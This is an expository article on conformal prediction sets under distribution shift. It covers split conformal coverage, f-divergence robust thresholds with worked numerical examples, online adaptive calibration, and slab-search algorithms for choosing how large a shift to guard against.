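# Prediction Sets Under Distribution Shift: f-Divergence Guarantees and Online Tracking of Drift

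## Prediction sets and why their guarantee depends on unchanged data

A prediction set is a set of possible answers, built to contain the true answer with a stated probability. A large set means the prediction is uncertain. A forecaster who says tomorrow's maximum temperature will be 21 degrees makes a point prediction. If she instead says it will be between 19 and 23 degrees, and such ranges contain the actual maximum nine times in ten, she gives a prediction set. In classification, the set is a list of labels, such as the diagnoses that an X-ray doesn't rule out.

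Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction sets around a predictive model. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s onwards, and much of the current interest in it comes from machine learning, where models are often too complicated to analyse directly. The method works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, but it does assume that new cases resemble those used to tune the sets. This assumption often fails because hospitals take in different patients, markets change and instruments age. Two modifications of the method can keep the guarantee under such changes. One enlarges the sets beforehand so that the guarantee holds for a range of altered distributions, and the other adjusts the sets as outcomes come in.

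### Split conformal prediction

Write x for the input and y for the outcome. The user picks an error rate α, say 0.1, and wants coverage of at least 1 − α, where coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome. Split conformal prediction is the common form in practice because it trains the model only once. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in steps that amount to the following:

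1. Divide the labelled data in two. Train the model on one part and keep the other, n examples that played no role in the training, as calibration data.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the model's prediction for x. For a numerical forecast f(x), the simplest choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the calibration examples.
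4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. This value is the threshold.
5. For a new input x, return every outcome y whose score s(x, y) does not exceed the threshold.

If the score is the absolute error, the prediction set is an interval that extends from the forecast by the threshold in each direction. The interval has the same width for every input, which is a poor fit when some inputs are noisier than others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local spread makes the intervals wider where the noise is greater. For classification, a common score is the negative of the model's estimated probability of the label, so the set contains every label whose estimated probability is above some cutoff. The coverage guarantee is the same for all of these scores. A bad model or a poorly chosen score makes the sets larger but doesn't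 weaken the guarantee.

When there are too few calibration examples, k exceeds n and there is no k-th smallest score. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) follows the convention of making the threshold infinite, so that the set contains every outcome. This happens with fewer than nine calibration examples at 90% coverage, and with fewer than 99 at 99%. Such a set is valid but useless, and coverage alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that returned every possible outcome nine times in ten and the empty set otherwise would have exactly 90% coverage without looking at the data.

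### Why the coverage is at least 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data, including the test case, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool, as when an analyst shuffles an archive and sets some records aside for testing. A series with an upward trend violates it, because orderings with the large values at the end are more likely than others.

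The score function came from separate data, so it can be treated as fixed here. If the n calibration examples and the test case are exchangeable, then so are their n + 1 scores, where the test score is the score of the true outcome. If no two scores are equal, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to n + 1, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1).

The threshold, however, comes from the n calibration scores alone, because nobody knows the test outcome yet. This turns out to make no difference. If the test score has rank k or lower among all n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the true outcome enters the set. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, the threshold among them, and the true outcome stays out. Hence

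P(the set contains the true outcome) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The excess over 1 − α is at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only add to the coverage.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score and the coverage is exactly 90%. With 100 examples, it is the 91st smallest and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the ordinary 90% quantile of the 100 scores, which is the 90th smallest, and the coverage would be 90/101, or 89.1%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses this simpler quantile, whose coverage shortfall is always less than 1/(n + 1).

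### What the probability averages over

The coverage level 1 − α is an average over random draws of both the calibration data and the test case. Someone who runs a forecasting system has only one calibration set and wants to know how often the prediction sets built from it will contain future outcomes. This is called training-conditional coverage, the probability that a prediction set contains the next outcome given the past data used to build it.

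Training-conditional coverage varies from one calibration set to another. In split conformal prediction, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1) if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the scores have no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. The mean is then 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points for n = 100 and just under one for n = 1000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) accordingly gives 88% to 92% as the typical range with 1000 calibration examples, and recommends using roughly that many.

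A user who wants a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, not just on average over them, can get one by accepting slightly larger prediction sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that running the procedure at the error rate α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) instead of α gives coverage of at least 1 − α on future cases, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. For n = 1000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that means aiming for 93.4% coverage. Vovk notes that the bound is crude, and a calculation from the Beta distribution lowers the target to a little over 91%. These results require more than exchangeability, because the quantiles of merely exchangeable scores need not settle near the true ones. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, found that some other conformal methods can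 have no such guarantee without further assumptions. One of these is full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for each candidate outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a deliberately perverse score with which this method misses every future outcome on a fraction of training sets close to α.

Coverage given the input is a stricter requirement, because the set must contain the outcome with probability 1 − α for each value of x separately. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives patients a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for enough of the older ones. When the input takes only a few values, setting a separate threshold for each value achieves coverage given the input. When the input is continuous, a method that guaranteed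 this coverage for every distribution would have to return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because, without some smoothness assumption, we can't rule out that outcomes behave unusually at exactly that x.

Weaker versions have much the same problem. For example, 95% coverage might be required in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall achieve this trivially, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. It is still possible to guarantee coverage within groups that the user names beforehand, or versions of coverage that weight errors by chosen functions of the input. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several of both.

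### Covariate shift, conditional shift and drift

Coverage given the input would also have held up under changes in the mix of patients. If sets are right 90% of the time for every kind of patient, they stay right 90% of the time however the mix changes, whereas ordinary coverage can change with the mix.

A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of outcomes given the input. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and the prediction sets always contain the outcome for A and never for B, so coverage is 90%. If B's share rises to 30%, coverage drops to 70%, although neither group has become harder to predict. If B's share falls to 5%, coverage rises to 95%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025)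 points out that a changed mix can lead to too little coverage or too much, and too much means the sets are larger than they need to be. The two-group example is extreme, but Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, found on nine ordinary regression data sets that even small shifts in the inputs often took coverage below its target.

A conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the outcome given the input. Suppose, for example, that forecast errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the input. With plenty of calibration data and the absolute error as score, the threshold for 90% coverage is close to 1.645, so the prediction set is the forecast plus or minus 1.645. If the standard deviation rises to 1.1 while the inputs and the model stay the same, this interval extends only 1.645/1.1, or about 1.50, standard deviations to either side.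 Coverage falls to about 86.5%, and misses rise by about a third, from 10% to 13.5%. If the standard deviation rises to 2, coverage falls to about 59%.

The rank argument fails here because a test error with standard deviation 2 tends to be larger than calibration errors with standard deviation 1. Its rank is therefore no longer uniform, and it lands in the top tenth about 41% of the time. More calibration data from before the change would not help, because the threshold would only converge to 1.645 and training-conditional coverage to about 59%.

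Under covariate shift, if the user knows the ratio of the new density of inputs to the old, weighting the calibration scores by this ratio restores the guarantee. The user can estimate the ratio with unlabelled inputs from the new population, though it is hard to estimate well in high dimensions. In principle the same weighting handles any shift whose density ratio is known. But for a conditional shift the ratio depends on x and y jointly, so knowing it requires knowing how outcomes now depend on inputs, which is what the user was trying to predict. Cauchois and colleagues add, citing the statistician Michael Jordan, that pure covariate shifts are typically no more plausible in practice than other kinds, especially where unrecorded factors affect both input and output. Anyone using a method that protects only against covariate shift therefore needs reason to believe that the relationship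 between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

Drift is change in the data distribution from one time step to the next. It is gradual unless called abrupt, and its course may be unknown or hard to estimate, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes. The term concerns timing, so drift can consist of covariate shift, conditional shift or both. If the standard deviation of the forecast errors climbs from 1 to 2 over a thousand days, the original interval's coverage falls slowly from 90% to 59%, with no single day on which it clearly stops being valid. Gibbs and Candès show an abrupt case in financial data, where a method with a fixed error rate failed to cover the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 crisis.

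### Fixing the level in advance or learning it

In the forecasting example, a larger threshold restores coverage in both cases. At a standard deviation of 1.1, the half-width has to be 1.81, which is about the 93% quantile of the old calibration scores. At a standard deviation of 2, it has to be 3.29, about the 99.9% quantile. The old scores can therefore still produce a valid set if the user chooses the right quantile level. In their related work section, Gibbs and Candès distinguish two ways of choosing that level, which require different information.

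Cauchois and colleagues fix the level in advance. They consider all distributions within a bounded f-divergence of the calibration distribution (an f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, using the ratio of their densities) and choose a level high enough for the worst of them. This requires calibration data and a bound on the size of the shift, but no data from after the shift, so it can protect the first prediction in a new hospital or market. But Gibbs and Candès observe that without data to estimate the actual shift, the method must use a single conservative level. A user who prepared for a standard deviation of 2 and met 1.1 would get 99.7% coverage from intervals about 80% wider than necessary. If the user prepared for 1.1 and met 2, coverage would still fall well short of 90%.

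Gibbs and Candès instead learn the level online. After each prediction, they raise the level slightly if the set missed the outcome and lower it slightly if the set contained it. They need no bound on the shift, and the distribution can keep changing throughout, whereas Cauchois and colleagues treat one calibration distribution and one test distribution. This approach requires repeated access to true outcomes, soon enough to use them for later predictions. It also reacts only to errors that have already happened, and the sets must still grow when the shift is severe. In a case study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the online method recovered its target coverage, but the sets became much less informative.

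## Coverage over every distribution in an f-divergence ball

To fix the level in advance, the user must specify which changes are possible. Cauchois and colleagues consider every distribution within a given f-divergence of the calibration distribution. They take this approach from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually aims to train a model that performs well under the worst shift. They leave the model and the score unchanged and adjust only the threshold.

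### Measuring a shift by density ratios

Let P₀ be the calibration distribution and P the distribution after the shift. For each case, the density ratio r is the density under P divided by the density under P₀, so r = 3 means that such cases have become three times as common. An f-divergence applies a penalty f to this ratio and averages the penalty over the calibration distribution:

D(P‖P₀) = E₀[f(r)].

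The function f must be convex, with f(1) = 0. The average of r under P₀ is 1, because the probabilities under P add up to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so the divergence is never negative. Common choices of f are:

- f(r) = r log r, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence
- f(r) = ½(r − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence
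- f(r) = ½|r − 1|, which gives total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ assign to any one event

The ½ in the chi-squared case is a convention. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) omits it, which doubles every chi-squared value. With the ½, the chi-squared and KL divergences are nearly equal for small shifts.

In the two-group example of covariate shift, group B's share of the population rose from 10% to 30%. The density ratio is 3 for everyone in B and 7/9 for everyone in A. The KL divergence is 0.7 log(7/9) + 0.3 log 3, or about 0.154, the chi-squared divergence is 0.222 and the total variation is 0.2. If B's share falls to 5% instead, coverage rises, but the KL divergence is still positive, at about 0.017, because a divergence measures the size of a change regardless of whether it makes prediction harder or easier.

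The f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every distribution P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ. If P gives positive probability to cases that were impossible under P₀, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains P. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call this a key limitation of f-divergences and instead use a distance based on moving probability from place to place.

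### From a shift in the cases to a shift in the scores

Users usually think about shifts in inputs and outcomes, but coverage depends only on the scores. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to draws from two distributions never increases the f-divergence between them. The score is a function of x and y, so if the shifted distribution of (X, Y) is within f-divergence ρ of the original, the shifted distribution of the score is too.

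This again follows from Jensen's inequality. Different cases can have the same score t. The density ratio of the scores at t is the average of the density ratios of those cases, weighted by how common they were before the shift. Since f is convex, the penalty on this average is at most the average of the individual penalties. Averaging over all values of t gives the inequality.

The divergence between the score distributions can be much smaller than the divergence between the distributions of cases. If a hospital starts to admit older patients but the model's errors have the same distribution at every age, the score distribution doesn't change, and the ordinary threshold still gives the right coverage. More generally, a threshold that works for every score distribution in the ball also works for any change in the cases, however large, that keeps the score distribution inside the ball. For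 example, a new camera might produce images that the old one could never have produced, which makes the divergence between the image distributions infinite, while the scores barely change.

Applications often need this step because a bound is available only for the raw data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) studies methods that monitor a running system and predict whether it will meet its specification. It assumes a bound on the f-divergence between whole trajectories, so it also needs a bound on how far functions of those trajectories can shift.

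### Why two cells are enough

The worst-case quantile is the largest 1 − α quantile of the scores over all distributions in the ball. Cauchois and colleagues reduce the search over these infinitely many distributions to a problem with one unknown number.

For a threshold t, let β be the probability under P₀ that a score is at most t. After the shift, this probability becomes z, which is the coverage of the prediction set with threshold t. The task is to find the lowest z that any distribution in the ball allows.

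Sort the scores into two cells, those up to t and those above t. The sorting is itself a function of the score, so by the data processing inequality it can't increase the divergence. Every distribution in the ball therefore satisfies

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ,

where the left side is the f-divergence between the two-cell distributions (z, 1 − z) and (β, 1 − β).

Conversely, for any z that satisfies this inequality, the ball contains a distribution with coverage exactly z. We can construct it by multiplying the old probability of every score up to t by z/β, and that of every score above t by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The density ratio then takes only these two values, and the divergence equals the left side of the inequality. The lowest possible coverage, which we call g(β), is thus the smallest z between 0 and 1 that satisfies the inequality.

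This function depends on f and ρ, but not on the distribution of the scores. It never decreases in β, and it rises strictly once it is above zero. The threshold t is therefore high enough if β is at least

g⁻¹(1 − α) = the largest β for which g(β) ≤ 1 − α.

This number is the adjusted level. The smallest threshold that gives the required coverage under every distribution in the ball is the ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at the adjusted level (Proposition 1 of Cauchois and colleagues). The adjusted level depends only on α, f and ρ, so a hospital and a bank that make the same choices use the same level, however different their scores are. Their thresholds differ only because they take the quantile of different sets of scores.

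The construction also gives the worst distribution, which raises the weight of every case with a score above the threshold by the same factor and lowers the weight of every other case by another. With the KL divergence, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the adjusted level is about 0.937. The 6.3% of cases above the threshold become 1.59 times as common and make up 10% of the new population, and the rest become 4% rarer.

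The two-group example has this form. Group B consists of all the cases that the sets miss, and every member of B becomes three times as common. This shift therefore lowers the coverage of the original prediction sets from 90% to 70%, the largest drop possible at a KL divergence of 0.154. Raising the threshold changes which distribution is worst, because only cases above the new threshold are still missed. A user who guards against the whole ball must therefore allow for a shift towards the highest scores within B, even if the actual shift makes all of B equally more common.

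### Computing the adjusted level

For the chi-squared divergence with f(r) = ½(r − 1)², the left side of the two-cell inequality simplifies to (β − z)²/(2β(1 − β)). Solving for z gives

g(β) = max(0, β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))).

Setting g(β) = 1 − α and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the adjusted level. With τ = 1 − α, it is

g⁻¹(τ) = (τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))) / (1 + 2ρ).

The 2020 text by Cauchois and colleagues prints the formula for g beside f(t) = (t − 1)², but the factor 2 under the root is correct only for f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Without the ½ in f, the formula should not have the 2. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the adjusted level is 0.935 with the ½ and 0.926 without it. Measuring ρ with the ½ and then using the formula without the 2 therefore gives sets that are too small.

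Even small radii matter because the loss of coverage grows with the square root of the radius. Over a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the coverage of an ordinary 90% prediction set can fall by about √(0.18ρ). At ρ = 0.01, that is 4.2 percentage points, which raises the miss rate from 10% to about 14.2%. Quadrupling the radius only doubles the loss.

The KL divergence has no such simple formula, but a binary search finds the level quickly. For β above 1 − α, the worst case has z = 1 − α, and the two-cell divergence rises with β. The user needs the largest β for which

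(1 − α) log((1 − α)/β) + α log(α/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the search starts with the range from 0.9 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.95, the left side is 0.0207, which is too large, so the level lies below 0.95. At 0.925 it is 0.0041, so the level lies above 0.925. At 0.9375 it is 0.0103, slightly too large. Each step halves the remaining range, and ten steps find the level to within 0.0001. The same search works for any f that satisfies the conditions of the theory.

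For a coverage target of 90%, the adjusted levels are:

| Radius ρ | Chi-squared, f = ½(r − 1)² | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.910 |
| 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| 0.10 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 1 |

Chi-squared requires lower levels than KL at the same radius because its penalty grows faster at large density ratios, so distributions in its ball can't increase the probability of rare cases as much. But the columns don't show which divergence gives the smallest sets, because the same shift has a different size under each divergence, and its total variation is often by far the largest.

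### Total variation

Cauchois and colleagues require f to be 1-coercive, meaning that f(r)/r grows without limit as r grows. This ratio is log r for the KL divergence and close to r/2 for chi-squared, so both qualify. For total variation it approaches ½, so their proof doesn't cover that case.

Suppose a shift gives probability 0.1 to a set of cases whose old probability was ε. Their density ratio is 0.1/ε, so they contribute ε f(0.1/ε) to the divergence. With the KL divergence, this contribution is 0.1 log(0.1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. If the cases above the threshold are rare enough, no distribution in the ball can give them a probability of 0.1, so some level below 1 is always sufficient. With total variation, the contribution is at most 0.05, and the loss of probability elsewhere adds at most another 0.05. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore includes distributions that move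 a tenth of the probability onto arbitrarily rare cases.

The lowest possible coverage is g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), because the shift can move a share ρ of the probability from below the threshold to above it. The adjusted level is therefore 1 − α + ρ, as long as this is less than 1. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states this formula and combines robust conformal prediction with simulated data to plan a robot's route among moving obstacles.

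Once ρ reaches α, the adjusted level is 1. A finite sample doesn't determine the upper end of the score distribution, so the conformal rule returns every possible outcome. For larger radii, even a threshold at the upper end of the calibration distribution would guarantee coverage of only 1 − ρ, because a share ρ of future scores could lie above it.

Ai and Ren write the same limit as g(1) ≥ 1 − α, a condition that the KL and chi-squared divergences always satisfy. For total variation they give α ≥ ρ/2, which is correct for f(r) = |r − 1|. Their definition includes a factor of ½, so the condition is α ≥ ρ.

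### What the ball costs in the forecasting example

The forecast errors considered earlier were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 90% interval had a half-width of 1.645. If the standard deviation changes to σ, the KL divergence of the new errors from the old ones is ½(σ² − 1) − log σ. The scores, which are the absolute errors, have the same divergence because both error distributions are symmetric about zero.

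Short of knowing the shift itself, the most favourable information a user could have is its exact divergence. Here we assume she knows this value and uses it as the radius of the ball. With plenty of calibration data, the outcomes are as follows.

| Divergence | Standard deviation rises to 1.1 | Standard deviation rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | ρ = 0.0097, level 0.937, half-width 1.86 | ρ = 0.81, level 0.99999, half-width 4.4 |
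| Chi-squared | ρ = 0.0114, level 0.937, half-width 1.86 | divergence infinite, no ball contains the shift |
| Total variation | ρ = 0.046, level 0.946, half-width 1.93 | ρ = 0.32, every outcome enters the set |
| Known shift | level 0.930, half-width 1.81 | level 0.999, half-width 3.29 |

For the small shift, an interval with half-width 1.86 is about 3% wider than necessary and contains 90.9% of outcomes after the shift. For the large shift, even the KL ball gives an interval a third wider than necessary, with coverage of about 97%, and the other two divergences give no usable interval.

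Most of the excess comes from reducing the distributions to two cells. The divergence measures all the differences between the old and new distributions, but coverage depends only on how much probability crosses the threshold. For the doubled standard deviation, a threshold of 3.29 is enough, and the two-cell divergence there is 0.37 out of a total of 0.81. The remaining 0.44 reflects how the errors redistribute on either side of the threshold. A user who knows only the total must allow for a distribution that uses all 0.81 to move cases across the threshold. At the adjusted level, that distribution makes the most extreme 1 in 82,000 cases about 8,200 times as common, without changing their relative frequencies. For the small shift, the two-cell divergence is 0.006 out of a total of 0.0097.

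The width of a robust prediction set also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Rahaman and colleagues write the robust threshold as the ordinary one plus a margin that depends on how far apart the quantiles of the scores lie. For normal errors, raising the level from 0.9 to 0.99999 increases the half-width from 1.645 to 4.4, a factor of 2.7. If the absolute errors followed an exponential distribution, the same change would increase it by a factor of 4.9. The same adjusted level can therefore widen prediction sets much more when the scores have heavy tails.

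The order of the two distributions also matters. If the standard deviation of a normal distribution rises from 1 to 2 and its mean stays fixed, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.81. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the divergence is 0.32. The ball uses the divergence of the future distribution from the calibration distribution, so an estimate from past changes should use the divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one.

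These figures all describe balls around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, or around the distribution of the resulting scores. Ai and Ren argue that a joint ball can be overly conservative in practice, because coverage must hold under the worst change in the inputs even when unlabelled data could show what the change is.

### The guarantee with a finite calibration set

The quantities so far assume that the user knows the distribution of calibration scores. In practice she has n scores, sorts them and takes the quantile at the adjusted level. Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues states the coverage this achieves. In the abstract they ask only for exchangeable data, but the theorem assumes that the calibration scores are independent draws from P₀ and that the test score is independent of them. Let ρ be the radius used to build the sets, β the adjusted level for ρ, and ρ* the true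 divergence of the test scores from the calibration scores. Then

P(the set contains the outcome) ≥ g*(⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1)),

where g* is the function g computed with ρ* in place of ρ.

The proof first fixes a calibration set and defines b as the probability under P₀ that a new score is at most the threshold. By the two-cell argument, coverage after the shift is at least g*(b). Since g* is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that the average of g*(b) over calibration sets is at least g* of the average b. Finally, the rank argument for exchangeable scores shows that the average b is at least ⌈nβ⌉/(n + 1).

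If the true shift is no larger than ρ, Corollary 2.1 turns this into a simpler bound. Coverage is at least

1 − α − c/(n + 1), where c = β g′(β)

and g′(β) is the slope of g at the adjusted level. With the KL divergence and α = 0.1, c is about 1.17 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.78 for ρ = 0.05. With 100 calibration examples and ρ = 0.01, the corollary guarantees 88.8%, and the theorem itself guarantees 89.2%. With 1000 examples, the corollary's shortfall is about a tenth of a percentage point.

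Corollary 2.2 removes the shortfall by raising the level a little further. Cauchois and colleagues define a slightly smaller error rate

αₙ = 1 − g((1 + 1/n)β)

and build the prediction set for αₙ instead of α. In terms of ranks, the user takes the k-th smallest calibration score, with k equal to β(n + 1) rounded up. This is the rule of ordinary split conformal prediction with β in place of 1 − α. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.01, the correction moves the threshold from the 94th smallest score to the 95th, and coverage is then at least 90% for every distribution in the ball.

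As before, the threshold must be infinite if k exceeds n, so a finite threshold at level β requires at least β/(1 − β) calibration examples. For 90% coverage, the minimum is nine examples with no shift, 15 for a KL radius of 0.01, 31 for a radius of 0.05, and about 82,400 for the radius of 0.81 that contains the doubled standard deviation.

The user could skip the correction and take the largest of fewer scores, but the guarantee would be weaker. With 1000 examples, Theorem 1 guarantees at least 81.4% coverage over this ball. Corollary 2.1 guarantees nothing, because the constant c is about 900. Both results are weak because 1000 scores contain hardly any information about events that happen once in 82,000 draws. If the user knew that the errors were normal, she could calculate the quantile from the fitted distribution, but the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

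These are averages over calibration sets, like the original conformal guarantee. For a single calibration set, Proposition 2 gives the floor g*(b) from the first step of the proof, which varies with b. For n = 1000 and a KL radius of 0.01, the standard deviation of b is about 0.76 percentage points. The slope of g at the adjusted level is about 1.25, so under a shift of the full size ρ, the standard deviation of the floor is about 0.95 points. The steeper g is at the adjusted level, the more an unlucky calibration set can lower the floor.

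### When the shift is larger than the radius

Theorem 1 doesn't require ρ* to be at most ρ. If the true shift is larger, the floor falls below 1 − α, but it falls gradually. With plenty of calibration data and the KL divergence, sets built for ρ = 0.01 have the following floors, compared with ordinary 90% sets:

| True KL divergence | Ordinary 90% sets | Sets built for ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 93.7% |
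| 0.01 | 85.5% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.10 | 74.3% | 80.4% |

A user who underestimates the shift by a factor of five raises the level from 0.9 to 0.937 instead of the necessary 0.969, but still has coverage of at least 84.7%.

The floor is the coverage under the worst distribution at each distance, and an actual shift may reduce coverage less. If the forecast errors' standard deviation rises to 1.23, the KL divergence is about 0.05, but an interval with half-width 1.86, built for ρ = 0.01, still contains about 87% of outcomes. If nothing changes, the same interval has 93.7% coverage and is 13% wider than the ordinary one. To know which row of the table applies, the user would need ρ*, which she can't learn from the calibration data alone.

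## Choosing how large a shift to guard against

Calibration data can't determine the radius ρ. Suppose two hospitals have identical calibration data. Next year, nothing changes at one, while at the other a new scanner doubles the standard deviation of the model's errors. Any rule that computes ρ from the calibration data gives both hospitals the same value, which is either larger than the first needs or too small for the second. To choose ρ, a user therefore has to assume something about how the future shift relates to what she can already observe.

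Many applications simply assume a bound on the shift. Rahaman and colleagues take the largest possible shift as an input to their robot planner, and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* does the same for monitoring. That paper notes that the assumed shift, the allowed failure probability and the number of calibration examples constrain one another, because the adjusted level can't exceed 1.

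Cauchois and colleagues instead estimate a plausible ρ from the variation within the calibration data. They reason that a population is often a mixture of groups, some harder to predict than others. If the prediction sets reach the target coverage in every group, they will still reach it when the proportions of the groups change. Models trained to minimise average error tend to do worse on rare groups, so they search for regions of the input space with high scores and choose ρ large enough to give the target coverage there.

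### Searching for regions with low coverage

Algorithm 1 of Cauchois and colleagues searches among slabs, where a slab is the part of the input space between two parallel planes. For a direction v, it contains the inputs x with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b. If v gives weight only to age, the slabs are age ranges, and other directions combine several inputs. The user sets the smallest share δ of the data that a slab may hold, since otherwise the search could single out a handful of missed cases. The steps are:

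1. Sample k directions from a distribution that represents plausible shifts.
2. For a candidate threshold q and each direction, find the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the calibration inputs.
3. Take the smallest q for which this lowest coverage is at least 1 − α in a share 1 − αᵥ of the directions. The user chooses αᵥ, the share of directions she is willing to leave unprotected.
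4. Convert q into a radius ρ.

To convert the threshold q into a radius, let β be the share of calibration scores at or below q. The radius is the two-cell divergence between (1 − α, α) and (β, 1 − β). If the calibration scores are distinct, the robust prediction set with this radius is exactly the set with threshold q. The choice of f therefore does not affect the sets that Algorithm 1 returns, only how we describe the other shifts those sets can withstand.

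If the errors in the forecasting example instead have standard deviation 1 on most days and 1.5 on the hottest fifth of days, the ordinary 90% interval has a half-width of 1.82 and covers the outcome on only 77.5% of the hot days. With δ = 0.2 and temperature as the direction, the hot days form the worst slab. Raising their coverage to 90% requires intervals that are 36% wider, with a half-width of 2.47, the 96.9% quantile of all the scores. That quantile corresponds to a KL radius of 0.051 or a chi-squared radius of 0.080.

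The estimated ρ of 0.051 is the radius whose threshold happens to be high enough for the slabs in the search, not an estimate of how far the distribution might move. If every future day were hot, the KL divergence of the new inputs from the old ones would be log 5, or 1.61, and even the distribution of the scores would lie outside the ball of radius 0.051. Coverage would still hold, because this shift harms coverage much less than the worst shift of the same size. Guarding against every distribution within a KL divergence of 1.61 would require a threshold that only one calibration score in 250 million exceeds.

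Finding the worst slab over all directions is a non-convex problem that becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, whereas searching one direction takes time proportional to the number of examples. Sampling directions makes the search feasible but can miss the direction that separates easy cases from hard ones. In a space with 1000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.03, so slabs along the random direction barely separate the two groups. A user who suspects a particular source of change, such as time or a patient's age, can add that direction to the sampled ones.

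Theorem 2 bounds the error from working with finite samples. It assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws and that the family of regions has a finite VC dimension V, a measure of how complicated the family is. For slabs, V grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the data and the sampled directions, the lowest coverage along a direction is at least

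1 − α − c√((V log n + t)/(δn))

for a share of at least 1 − αᵥ − c√((1 + t)/k) of all directions. The minimum slab size in this statement is slightly larger than δ, and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so a user can't calculate the shortfall for her own data. The bound does show what matters. The product δn is roughly the number of calibration examples in the smallest slab, and more inputs require more of them. If the scores have a continuous distribution, a companion bound rules out drastic overcoverage in a share of close to αᵥ of the directions.

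The theorem's guarantee covers future data if the inputs come from slabs of the calibration population, or a mixture of such slabs, and the distribution of outcomes given inputs is unchanged. Applying the guarantee in practice requires the separate assumption that future data will meet these conditions.

### Finding a single bad direction

Algorithm 2 replaces the sampled directions with one that it estimates. It splits the calibration data in two and fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs in one half. The fitted coefficients give the direction in which the scores rise fastest. In the other half, the algorithm finds the smallest threshold with coverage of at least 1 − α in every slab along this direction that holds a share δ of the data. It then converts this threshold into ρ as before. One regression usually takes less computation than a search along many directions.

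Theorem 3 gives conditions under which protecting this one direction is enough. The main condition uses stochastic dominance. One distribution of scores dominates another if, for every value t, it gives at least as much probability to scores of t or more. Cauchois and colleagues assume that there is a direction v* with two properties:

- As the cutoff τ rises, the scores of the cases with xᵀv* ≥ τ become larger in the sense of stochastic dominance.
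- If a cutoff along some other direction leaves at least as large a share of the population, the scores of the cases beyond it are no larger in the same sense.

In other words, a single direction is the worst at every threshold. The theorem also assumes that the score function converges as the sample grows, that the estimated direction converges to v*, and that the scores and the projected inputs have continuous distributions. Under these assumptions, the lowest coverage over all half-spaces that hold at least a share δ of the population is at least 1 − α in the limit. If ties between scores also become negligible, this lowest coverage converges to 1 − α.

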